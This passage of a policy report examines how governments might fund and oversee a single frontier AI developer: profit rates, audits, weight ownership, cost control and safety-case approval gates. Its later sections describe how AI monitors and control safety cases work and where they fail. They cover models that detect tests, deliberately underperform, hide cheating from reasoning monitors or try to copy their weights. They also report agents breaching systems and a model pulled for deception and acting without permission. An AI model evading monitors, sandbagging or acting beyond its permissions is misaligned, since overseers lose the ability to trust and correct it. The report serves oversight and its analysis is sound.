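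The Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO) recommends a baseline profit rate each year, and the defence secretary sets it. For contracts signed from 1 April 2026 the rate is 9.10 percent, up from 8.56 percent, according to SSRO's *2026 contract profit rate assessment* (2026). To calculate it, SSRO takes the median profit on costs in a group of public and private companies, adjusts it for the cost of capital and averages the results over several years. Officials then adjust the baseline for each contract's cost risk, performance incentives and the capital the supplier has tied up. The rates for that capital average 4.49 percent.

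This method suits a country with one AI developer because the baseline comes from other companies' accounts, which the developer can't manipulate. But profit is a small part of the price. On £1 billion of costs, one percentage point of profit is worth £10 million, while officials could waste £100 million by accepting an unnecessary training run.

When profit is set as a percentage of costs, a developer can also earn profit on bills it passes on from other companies. At the baseline rate, £1,000 million of allowable costs earns £91 million. If £800 million of those costs is rented computing power, about £73 million of the profit comes from the rent. The government could avoid paying that £73 million by renting or buying the computing power directly.

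A company wholly owned by the British government can have a baseline profit rate of zero if both sides agree. This would stop a state-owned developer from profiting at the taxpayer's expense, but it would also leave officials with little or no fee to withhold for poor work.

### Audits that arrive years late

American and British officials both need auditors who can check a supplier's costs in time to act on them. The US Department of Energy is a discouraging example. Since 2021, its inspector general has used a special division to audit the costs that laboratory contractors claim. A 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Department of Energy*, found that the inspector general hadn't properly assessed the resources these audits would need. GAO recommended estimating the long-term cost of every option for completing them. According to GAO, that recommendation was still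 open in January 2026, when the inspector general expected to finish the estimates by June.

The audits can be very late. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC's Statement of Cost Incurred and Claimed* (2026) examines the $5.87 billion that a contractor claimed for running two nuclear weapons plants in fiscal years 2016 to 2018. It came out in March 2026, more than seven years after fiscal year 2018 ended. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Costs Incurred and Claimed for Fiscal Year 2021* (2026) came out more than four years after the year it covers.

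An auditor working seven years behind would only recently have finished checking what OpenAI spent on its first GPT model, from 2018. Officials can still recover money after an audit that late, but they can't use it to decide whether to fund the next training run. An AI contract should therefore let auditors see the developer's accounts and computing records during the work. Feinberg's August memo proposed something similar for defence suppliers, with software that would draw cost data directly from their financial systems.

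### Ownership of weights, data and code

No existing contract with a single frontier AI developer can serve as a template, so governments have to draw the terms from experience in other industries.

A government that pays for a model doesn't automatically own it. Under American defence rules, the government's rights in software that isn't already a commercial product generally depend on who paid to develop it. The government gets unlimited rights if it paid for everything and much narrower rights if the company did. If both paid, the government can normally let another contractor use the software, but only for government work. A single developer's model would probably be funded by both, because it would build on the company's earlier models. The rules also weren't written with model weights in mind.

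The contract should therefore list what the developer must deliver and what the government may do with it. The list should include:

- the finished weights, the copies saved during training, and any version without safeguards;
- the training data, or records exact enough to rebuild them, with the necessary licences;
- the code for preparing data and for training, testing and running the model;
- the records of experiments, including failed ones, that show why the engineers made their choices.

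With the weights alone, the government could keep using the current model, but a new team would struggle to build the next one. Similarly, the Pentagon didn't secure all the technical data it would need to maintain the F-35 fighter, so it still depends heavily on Lockheed Martin. A government can get rights to such data most cheaply while rival developers still exist, before it gives one of them the exclusive contract.

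Delivery only at the end of the contract would be too late if the developer failed or refused to cooperate halfway through. The developer could instead deposit an encrypted copy at each major stage, with two institutions each holding part of the key. The storage site would need the same protection against theft as the developer's own site. Officials should also occasionally test that they can decrypt and run the copy.

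### Inspectors and computing costs

Ordinary audit clauses give officials access to financial records. AI inspectors also need access, without giving notice, to the weights, training data, staff and data centres. Marks and colleagues' experiment on hidden objectives shows why access to the model's answers isn't enough. The audit clause should also bind cloud companies and other subcontractors. A statute should give inspectors the same rights, because suing over a broken clause takes time and the officials who could sue may be the ones waiting for the model.

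Cloud companies have invested in several leading AI developers, so the state's developer might rent chips from one of its own shareholders. The contract should cap the rent at what unrelated customers pay for similar capacity. It should also require the developer to log every large computing job and its purpose, so that officials can see whether it has used publicly funded chips for private work.

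If the government bought the chips itself, it would avoid paying the developer a profit on chip rental and would keep the chips when the contract ended. However, it would bear the loss when newer chips made its own obsolete, and public purchasing might be too slow.

### Fees linked to safety

An incentive to save money can discourage safety work. In the example contract, a developer that skipped $50 million of tests would raise its fee by $10 million, and an official who ordered a pause costing $100 million would cut the developer's fee by $20 million. The government can avoid both effects by reimbursing required tests separately from the target cost and raising the target when it orders a pause. Auditors would then have to check whether the developer had labelled ordinary expenses as safety tests.

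A government could also tie part of the fee to safety, but the evidence that officials will use such fees well is poor. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined three nuclear clean-up contracts, worth about $18.5 billion, that required contractors to find and report their own faults. It found no evidence that officials had withheld any fee in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 because a contractor did this badly.

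At Los Alamos, officials counted the contractor's progress in checking its own work as a strength for 2023. That year, a review the contractor had commissioned found that its managers hadn't properly adopted its self-checking system. A breakdown in staff training also stopped work and caused a 90-day delay. Officials had never defined good self-checking, which made it hard to penalise a contractor for doing it badly. Three contracts can't represent the whole department, and cleaning up nuclear waste is very different from training AI. But vague criteria would probably be at least as much of a problem in AI, where experts disagree about what counts as safe.

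The developer's fee should reward prompt reports, completed tests and repairs that inspectors have checked, with a large deduction for any serious fault the developer concealed. It should not reward reporting few incidents, because the developer could earn the money by hiding them. GAO reports that contractors have an interest in presenting favourable figures, and that officials at one site had seen a contractor understate how serious a problem was. Officials who aren't responsible for delivering the model should decide how much of the fee the developer has earned.

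### Taking over the work

Step-in rights let a buyer temporarily take over a supplier's work without waiting for a court to end the contract. British rail contracts have let the government replace a failing operator without stopping the trains. It did this on the East Coast main line in 2018, when the private operator couldn't meet its financial commitments. Service continued partly because the staff moved to the new public operator and the old one had owned neither the track nor most of the trains.

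An AI developer would be harder to take over, because its best researchers could resign and a cloud company might own its computers. The contract should therefore settle the following in advance:

- the events that allow a takeover, such as bankruptcy, a foreign purchase, a serious concealed danger or a refusal to admit inspectors;
- access to buildings, passwords and encryption keys;
- the cloud company's agreement to keep supplying computing power to whoever takes over;
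- retention payments for the staff who know how to secure and run the models.

The team that steps in should first secure the weights and stop any training, then keep essential services running. It should start new training only after a separate safety decision. A president might use a takeover to get hold of models without safeguards, so the contract should require two independent institutions to approve any takeover other than a short emergency halt.

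If the operator changes permanently, the outgoing developer should have to help its successor at cost for perhaps a year and let its staff join the new operator. To test whether the handover could work, an outside team could try once a year to run the current model and train a small one, using only what the developer had delivered. If the team failed, officials could withhold part of the fee until the developer supplied what was missing.

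A credible option to hand over the work would also strengthen the government's position in negotiations, because the price of switching operators would limit what the developer could demand, much as a rival's bid would. But the government would have to pay every year to keep a second team capable of taking over.

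## Estimating and controlling cost and schedule

A contract settles who pays for an overrun, but officials still need to judge what the work should cost and notice overruns early. Governments use roughly the same procedure for most large projects. People outside the programme estimate the cost and compare it with similar past projects. A senior official then approves a baseline, which is the cost, schedule and scope used to measure later performance. The government releases money in stages, checks progress regularly, and must make a formal decision if costs rise too far above the baseline.

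A single AI developer would spend much of its money on data centres and much of the rest on research. This procedure suits data centres but not research. The data centres alone could be very expensive. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

### Estimates from outside the programme

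The developer's engineers know the project best, but they also want the government to approve it. An independent estimator uses the same technical information and supplier prices to produce a new estimate. Since 2011 Congress has required such an estimate for US Department of Energy projects above $100 million, once before officials approve the baseline and again before construction starts, according to GAO's July 2026 study *DOE Project Streamlining*.

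An independent estimator can still be too optimistic if she assumes, as the engineers do, that nothing unusual will go wrong. Reference-class forecasting corrects for this by starting from what similar projects cost in the end. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner draw on a database of more than 16,000 of them. Only 8.5 percent met their targets for both cost and time. The size of the overruns, after inflation, depended heavily on the type of project:

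| Type of project | Average overrun | Share with an overrun of 50 percent or more | Average overrun within that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Defence | 53% | 21% | 253% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Suppose the developer estimates that a data centre will cost $10 billion. If the project overruns as much as an average building project, officials should expect to pay about $16 billion. The developer could reply that data centres are more like solar farms, because builders improve as they repeat the same unit many times. That argument is reasonable, but the developer has an incentive to make it because it removes about $6 billion from the expected cost. Someone outside the programme should therefore choose which type of project to use for comparison before seeing the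 developer's estimate.

Averages can also mislead. The figures for information technology imply that the 82 percent of projects without a large overrun finished slightly under budget, while the rest cost more than five times what was planned. A reserve equal to the average overrun, 73 percent, would be too much for most projects and far too little for the others. Officials facing that kind of risk need an early chance to stop a project more than they need a bigger reserve.

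Frontier training runs have no good reference class, because few organisations have carried them out and most of those keep the costs private. A government that plans to merge its AI companies should first collect their records of past runs, including failed ones, while it still has several companies to compare.

### Approving the project in stages

The Department of Energy divides a construction project into five "critical decisions". The right-hand column shows how they might apply to an AI data centre:

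| Decision | What officials approve | A possible AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CD-0 | The need for a project | More computing power for planned models |
| CD-1 | The preferred option, with a range for cost and completion | A new government site instead of rented capacity |
| CD-2 | The baseline | 500 megawatts for $10 billion in four years |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | Building work and orders for power equipment |
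| CD-4 | Completion or the start of operations | Handover after tests at full load |

At each decision, officials can withhold the next payment, and they can also require safety approval. Refusing is easiest before construction starts, but officials can keep some control afterward by delaying most of the chip orders until the site is nearly ready. Chips are usually the largest cost, and they lose value quickly.

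If officials fix the baseline before the design is mature, they will measure the developer against a guess, but if they wait too long, costs can grow without breaching any limit. In 2021 U.S. officials approved a preliminary cost range of up to $10.65 billion for a plutonium plant at the Savannah River nuclear site. GAO reports that the plant may now cost as much as $25 billion, and it still has no approved baseline. In February 2026 GAO found 12 major nuclear-security projects at this early stage. At eight of them, work was on hold, designs were changing or running into problems, or project teams were still working out how those problems would affect their estimates. Officials should therefore limit growth in the preliminary range too.

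### Measuring progress with earned value

Once work begins, a developer that has spent less than planned may be efficient, or it may be late. Spending alone doesn't show which, so earned value compares the money spent with the budgeted cost of the work finished.

Suppose a data centre has a total budget of $10 billion. By the time of a review, the developer should have finished work budgeted at $4 billion. It has finished only $3 billion of that work, and has spent $4.5 billion:

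Cost efficiency = work done ÷ money spent = $3bn ÷ $4.5bn = 0.67

Schedule efficiency = work done ÷ work planned = $3bn ÷ $4bn = 0.75

Projected total = total budget ÷ cost efficiency = $10bn ÷ 0.67 = $15bn

The developer is getting 67 cents of planned work for each dollar it spends, and at that rate the data centre will cost $5 billion more than its budget. An official who saw only the spending would think the project was $500 million, or 12.5 percent, over plan.

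The $15 billion projection assumes that the remaining work will overrun its budget at the same rate as the work done so far. The developer will probably say that the early problems were exceptional, but even if all the remaining work cost exactly what was planned, the total would be $11.5 billion. To finish within $10 billion, the developer would have to complete the remaining $7 billion of work for $5.5 billion, an efficiency of 1.27, almost twice what it has managed so far. In 1993 David Christensen and Scott Heise found that cost efficiency on 155 American defence contracts had usually stabilised by the time the work was a fifth complete. That finding may not apply to AI data centres, but it gives officials a reason to be sceptical of a promised recovery.

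The method suits data centres because an inspector can count most of what the developer has finished, such as working transformers, cooled halls and installed chips that have passed their tests. Officials should give no credit for partly finished tasks unless someone can check how much is done. Otherwise, a task can stay "90 percent complete" for a year. They should also check that the developer hasn't overvalued the early tasks, which would overstate its progress in the first reports.

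According to *FY26 NDAA*, a commentary on the American defence act of December 2025, the exemption that frees many AI companies from providing certified cost data also frees them from earned-value requirements. The contract should therefore expressly require earned-value reports.

### What to measure in research

Earned value needs a list of tasks that adds up to the finished product, which frontier research doesn't have. Suppose a developer plans ten experiments at $100 million each to find a better training method, and the first six fail. The researchers may have ruled out the worst ideas and be close to an answer, or the whole approach may never work, so nobody can say whether 60 percent of the work is done. If the developer counts each completed experiment as $100 million of progress, its cost efficiency will be 1.0 however little it learns.

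A large training run can use all its planned computing power on time and still produce a disappointing model, so the share of computation finished is easy to track but doesn't show whether the run has succeeded. Earned value would also count a run that the developer stopped for safety reasons as unfinished work, so the developer would score worse for being careful.

For research, it is better to fix the budget and the schedule and let the results vary. The official with the $5 billion request for computing power could release $250 million for a series of smaller runs. Before the runs began, she and the developer would write down what the developer expected to happen, what result would justify the next payment, and what result would end the work.

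She could then record how accurate the developer's predictions were. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but the report says other abilities remained hard to predict. A developer that regularly forecasts its results well has earned some trust when it asks for a larger run, but if its forecasts are poor, the next step should be smaller.

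Other useful measures include:

- the share of computing time that went to planned work, to failed runs and to work nobody had approved;
- whether an outside team, given the code and data, gets the same results from the small experiments behind a large request;
- the model's score on tests that officials have kept secret, so that the developer can't train for them.

None of these produces a projected total like the $15 billion above. Officials can use them to judge whether the next $250 million is likely to be well spent, which is probably as much as anyone can know about this kind of research. Dividing the funding into small payments will slow the work, so officials should agree to decide on each payment within days.

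### A rule that forces a decision

Officials who see a bad cost report may prefer to wait for the next one before acting. The United States tries to prevent this for major weapons programmes with the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which Congress first passed in 1982. The current thresholds, in the U.S. Code's *CHAPTER 325*, apply to the inflation-adjusted cost per unit, which is usually the full cost of developing, building and buying a weapon divided by the number of weapons.

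| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress and sends it a detailed report |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% | The defence secretary must end the programme unless he certifies that it should continue |

Either figure is enough for a breach. The comparison with the original baseline stops officials from hiding growth by repeatedly resetting the baseline. Two successive increases of 24 percent would each fall just short of a critical breach of the current baseline, but they compound to 54 percent over the original.

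After a critical breach, the defence secretary has to find the causes and estimate the cost of the alternatives. To save the programme, he must certify to Congress that:

- it is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability for less money;
- the Pentagon's independent cost office considers the new estimate reasonable;
- it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it;
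- its management can control costs from now on.

If he does so, he must also restructure the programme and withdraw its most recent milestone approval, which allowed it to enter its current phase. Until the programme regains that approval, the Pentagon can sign new contracts for it only as far as the restructuring requires.

The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that the rule takes effect only after costs have grown, and that the defence secretary can then reinstate the programme himself. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the December 2025 act also raised the size at which a programme counts as major, so the rule now covers fewer programmes.

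Congress may tighten it. POGO, a watchdog group, asked for faster reporting, the inclusion of maintenance costs, and a congressional vote on any programme that has a second critical breach. The House put two of these changes in its defence bill for 2027, but the Senate committee's text has none. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the bill on 17 November.

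An AI developer also doesn't produce identical units like missiles. A government could use the cost per megawatt of a data centre, but that can fall while the total bill rises. If a 500-megawatt site costs $10 billion, each megawatt costs $20 million. If the developer then doubles the site's capacity for another $6 billion, the cost per megawatt falls to $16 million, but the government pays 60 percent more in total. The rule for an AI developer should therefore also cover total spending.

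### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's Minuteman III nuclear missiles, is a good test of the Nunn-McCurdy rule because it has only one supplier. Boeing withdrew from the competition in 2019, complaining that Northrop Grumman had gained an unfair advantage by buying a major maker of rocket motors. In 2020 Northrop Grumman won a $13.3 billion contract as the only bidder, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sentinel ICBM Exceeds Projected Cost by 37 Percent*.

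In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per Sentinel missile had risen by at least 37 percent, from $118 million to about $162 million, Breaking Defense reported. The increase was a critical breach under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, and the Pentagon's review found that costs had grown more than the Air Force had reported. By July the Pentagon's independent cost office expected even a modified programme to cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the September 2020 estimate. Most of the growth came from the launch sites and command centres, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*.

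The Pentagon continued the programme anyway. It certified that Sentinel was essential and that nothing cheaper would do the same job, but it withdrew the milestone approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the work. Outsiders can't easily judge the decision because the Pentagon announced the result without releasing its analysis of the causes, as the Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up*.

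The lack of competition may not explain much of the overrun, since a second bidder might also have relied on the Air Force's original plan to convert the old Minuteman sites. GAO lists the lack of an integrated master schedule, a single timetable for the whole programme, among the weaknesses behind the breach. But having one supplier and no substitute made cancellation a weak threat. It would also be a weak threat against a single AI developer, because a government that had merged or barred all the rivals could easily certify that it had no alternative.

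More than two years after the decision, nobody outside the programme knows what Sentinel will cost. In February 2026 officials promised a new estimate by the end of the year (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026). In April General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators that it would be ready in the summer (Salem, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*, 2026). In September he said, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now", though he thought the cost was within the range already discussed (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026).

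The missile itself is making better progress. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reports that engineers assembled a full inert version in September and that the Air Force plans a first flight in June 2027. GAO had expected the flight in 2028, but the Air Force told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the programme had advanced since GAO did its work.

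The launch sites remain the main uncertainty. In October the Air Force announced that it could not convert the old silos and would build new ones. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force may need to buy land for 120 of them. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reports that the environmental review of the new plan should end in spring 2028. But the Pentagon may restore the milestone approval as early as this December, so it could set a new baseline more than a year before it has settled where all the silos will go.

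The Air Force is studying whether it could keep Minuteman III running until 2050, according to GAO. An old missile can stay in service while officials debate its replacement. An AI developer's current model could also stay in use for a while, which gives officials a little more freedom to refuse the next one.

An automatic penalty on a single developer will be more believable if it falls on one project instead of the whole organisation. A critical breach on a data centre project could freeze new construction and large training runs until the legislature approves a revised plan. The freeze should spare safety testing and security, because officials would hesitate to impose one that stopped them.

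### Giving approval powers to laboratory directors

The Department of Energy has begun to loosen its controls to build faster. In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered that officials could delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million, six times the previous limit, and that projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion would need fewer independent reviews. In January 2026 the department had 80 active construction and equipment projects at the contractor-operated sites that GAO studied, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion.

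The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, then gave laboratory directors the power to approve 20 projects at the critical decision points. The 20 include a $150 million supercomputer project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. (One of the 20 is too small to count among the 80, and another had already finished.) The directors work for the contractors, so the head of the organisation doing the work now decides whether it may proceed. Lawyers at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, advised that only federal officials could hold this power, so that agency has kept it.

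The department has a fairly strong case for speeding up small, routine projects. Its officials told GAO that laboratory directors were already checking documents that senior officials in Washington then checked again. Cutting the second check could save time and let reviewers concentrate on projects in trouble. Poorly coordinated reviews can also delay work without improving it. The Office of Science kept authority over eight eligible projects for reasons such as staff shortages, poor performance and nuclear hazards, and it can take authority back from a director whose project goes wrong.

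The new policy would end the requirement for annual expert reviews during construction on projects below $1 billion, though officials could still ask for one. The evidence favours regular reviews. In 2008 GAO found that frequent reviews by independent experts had helped the Office of Science catch problems before they affected cost or schedule, and a year later it removed the office from its list of high-risk programmes. The weapons agency's own investigation of its Uranium Processing Facility, a much larger project, found that weak supervision of the contractor and unreliable data had delayed news of serious cost growth.

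It is still unclear how far the cuts will go. In March 2026 the formal revision of the department's rules was on hold, and the Office of Science had no date for reducing reviews of its larger projects. The office that monitors projects across the department lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025, according to GAO, so it has fewer people to notice problems.

The department also had no way to tell whether the changes were working. Officials had set no targets for time or money saved, and the Office of Science had not estimated either and did not plan to. Officials intended to rely on each contractor's annual performance review, which covers one site at a time. After GAO objected, the department agreed to compare streamlined projects with similar traditional ones by 30 September 2027.

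That comparison could easily make the new policy look better than it is. The Office of Science did not delegate some of its troubled and technically difficult projects, so the ones it did delegate would probably have done better anyway. Fifteen of the 20 had also started construction by January 2026, after officials had made most of the important decisions. A fairer test would match projects by type, difficulty and past performance before anyone looks at the results, or randomly choose which eligible projects to delegate. It would also need cost data checked by someone other than the contractor.

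## Setting the safety evidence required before each stage

Releasing money in stages gives officials several chances to stop a project that costs too much, and approval gates give them similar chances to stop one that is too dangerous. To pass a gate, the developer needs permission from someone with the authority to refuse, so the supervisor has to decide in advance what evidence would justify approval.

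Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four gates in the life of each model. Before each one, the technical team presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A separate risk team estimates how likely each serious outcome is. Her expert board then votes, and going ahead takes a supermajority. She leaves the detailed contents of each case open, but they might look like this:

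| Gate | What the developer submits | What happens if the board refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before pre-training | The training plan, abilities predicted from smaller models, and proof that the site can protect the weights | The run doesn't start |
| After pre-training | Tests of the raw model, compared with the predictions | The weights stay locked away, and nobody trains the model further |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of the finished model, results of attacks on its safeguards, a list of permitted uses, and an emergency plan | Staff can't use the model, or can use it only for the tasks the board accepts |
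| Before each widening of permissions | The model's record so far, and a revised case for the new access | The model keeps the access it already has |

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the evidence has to be indirect. Refusing permission at this stage also wastes the least money and work. After pre-training, a refusal no longer removes the danger, because the weights exist and somebody could steal them. A board that refuses then should also decide whether the developer must delete the weights or, if not, how it will guard them.

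The board will have to decide many times whether to widen a model's permissions, and small increases can add up. Members who let a model read staff email in March, run code in April and rent computing power in May might not have approved all three at once. Each new case should therefore cover the model's total access.

Hastings-Woodhouse's list has a gap between the end of pre-training and internal deployment. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Models can do damage during this phase or related tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A government should probably add a gate before any large RL run.

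OpenAI has already delayed or cancelled some of its own plans on safety grounds. In August it held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller ones to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL, so the cancellation set development back one stage but did not waste the whole training run.

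### A small safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

Suppose the developer wants 500 of its engineers to use a new model as a coding assistant for six months, inside a computing cluster with no internet connection. The board is worried that the model might copy its own weights to an outside computer. The developer claims that, within this scope, any such attempt would fail or staff would stop it in time. Its case has three layers:

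| Argument | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't reach outside computers | Testers attacked the cluster for a month and never got out | The engineers' cluster has the same settings as the one the testers attacked | Someone finds an open connection |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | They flagged 196 of 200 attempts that testers planted | Real attempts would resemble the planted ones | The model stops writing down its plans |
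| Staff would stop it in time | They cut the model off within ten minutes in 19 of 20 drills, and copying the weights would take six hours | The limit on outgoing data stays in place | An engineer raises the limit |

The right-hand column is the most useful for a supervisor because it shows when the approval should lapse. In September, one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training to query a public chatbot. Under this safety case, a discovery like that would require the developer to withdraw the model until it had made a new case.

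A real safety case would also cover sabotage and misuse by staff. In a set of outline cases from 2024, Anthropic expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

The example relies on safeguards. A developer could also argue that its model isn't capable of serious harm, or that it is capable but can be trusted not to cause any. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, have helped sketch a case of each kind.

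An inability argument is that a model is too weak to do serious damage. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) makes this argument for cyberattacks by breaking the risk into specific scenarios and testing whether the model can do the tasks each one requires. This is the easiest argument to support while models are weak, but it gets harder to support as they improve. In August, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, so it could no longer rely on this argument for them.

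*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal the company's data. Testers build versions of the agent that do try, and measure how often the safeguards stop them. The developer doesn't have to know whether the real agent would try to steal data, because the testers assume it would. But the testers must be at least as good at attacking the safeguards as the real agent is, which gets harder with each generation of models.

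The argument from trust would still work for a model too capable to contain. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues propose training a model by having copies of it argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, and the sketch lists research problems that its argument depends on solving.

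OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and that alignment matters more as the model gains access. This shift is hard to avoid because a completely isolated model isn't much use. But it means that decisions at the later gates, where a mistake could do the most damage, have to rely on the argument that the model is aligned, which has the weakest evidence.

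### What 30,000 clean trials would show

Suppose testers give a model 30,000 chances to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰

That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 in 10,000, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the real rate is no higher. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives about the same limit. Whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how much people use the model. If staff gave it a million comparable tasks a day, that rate would produce about 100 failures a day.

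Even this modest result depends on three assumptions. One is that the trials are independent. Testers might write 300 scenarios and reword each 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they have only 300 independent trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

The trials must also represent the work the model will do. Testers who use last month's coding requests will learn little about how the model would behave with control of a bank account, so they need new trials when the model is given wider permissions. They also need new trials after a failure, because a model retrained until it passes the same 30,000 trials may have learned only how to pass those. The board should see the results for every version, including those that failed.

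Finally, the model must not detect that it is being tested. If it identifies four-fifths of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 6,000 count, which raises the limit to 1 in 2,000. The true figure could be much worse, because the scenarios that offer a chance to do serious harm are often the most artificial. The model might identify all of these as tests, and the testers might not know.

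### Models that recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell a test from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several yes-or-no questions about every record. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but newer models have since overtaken it in general ability, so the top score could well be higher now.

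Because the researchers asked directly, their scores don't measure how often models doing ordinary work wonder whether they are being tested, but some evidently do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the share of tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. They also cite several studies in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

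This weakens the argument from trust most directly, since a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. It also weakens the argument from inability, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. It weakens the argument from safeguards less, provided that the testers produce the hostile behaviour themselves.

Officials who read a model's reasoning, the working that many models write before they answer, may not learn whether it has recognised a test. A model can recognise one without writing that down, so Li and colleagues treat written remarks about being tested as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so in its reasoning only about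 25 percent of the time.

Written reasoning also seems to be becoming less informative. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable. An open letter by three of the company's former safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mentions a drop in monitors' ability to follow the reasoning of Astra-class models. Neither source gives the size of the change. The developer in the example therefore can't assume that monitors which caught 196 of 200 planted attempts by one model would do as well with its successor, and would have to repeat the experiment.

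Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as safety evidence. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A board should therefore ask whether anyone scored the model on its written reasoning during training.

### Why nuclear and aviation limits don't transfer

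Regulators in other industries often set numerical limits on risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit for new reactor designs, which is less than one large-scale core meltdown in 10,000 years. American and European aviation regulators expect each type of system failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived that figure from the historical rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight hours, with system failures causing roughly a tenth of them. Assuming an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, they divided that tenth equally among them, which gives one in a billion flight hours for each.

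Manufacturers don't prove this with test flights, because that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from long use. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts, and so does its backup, both should fail together once in 10,000. They then add an allowance for events that could disable both, such as a flood.

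The AI developer could try the same calculation. Suppose one escape attempt in 100 would get past the network barriers, which is about the upper limit that 300 failed attacks would support. The monitors catch 98 percent of attempts and staff respond in time in 95 percent of drills, so together they should stop about 93 percent of the attempts that get through. Multiplying the figures gives roughly one successful escape in every 1,450 attempts.

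This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a model capable of finding a gap in the network may also be able to evade the monitors. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past the network also gets past the monitors, and the figure goes back to 1 in 100. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often floods and fires disable several pumps at once. Joint failures are harder to estimate for AI because nobody has comparable records and a model may search for ways around a safeguard.

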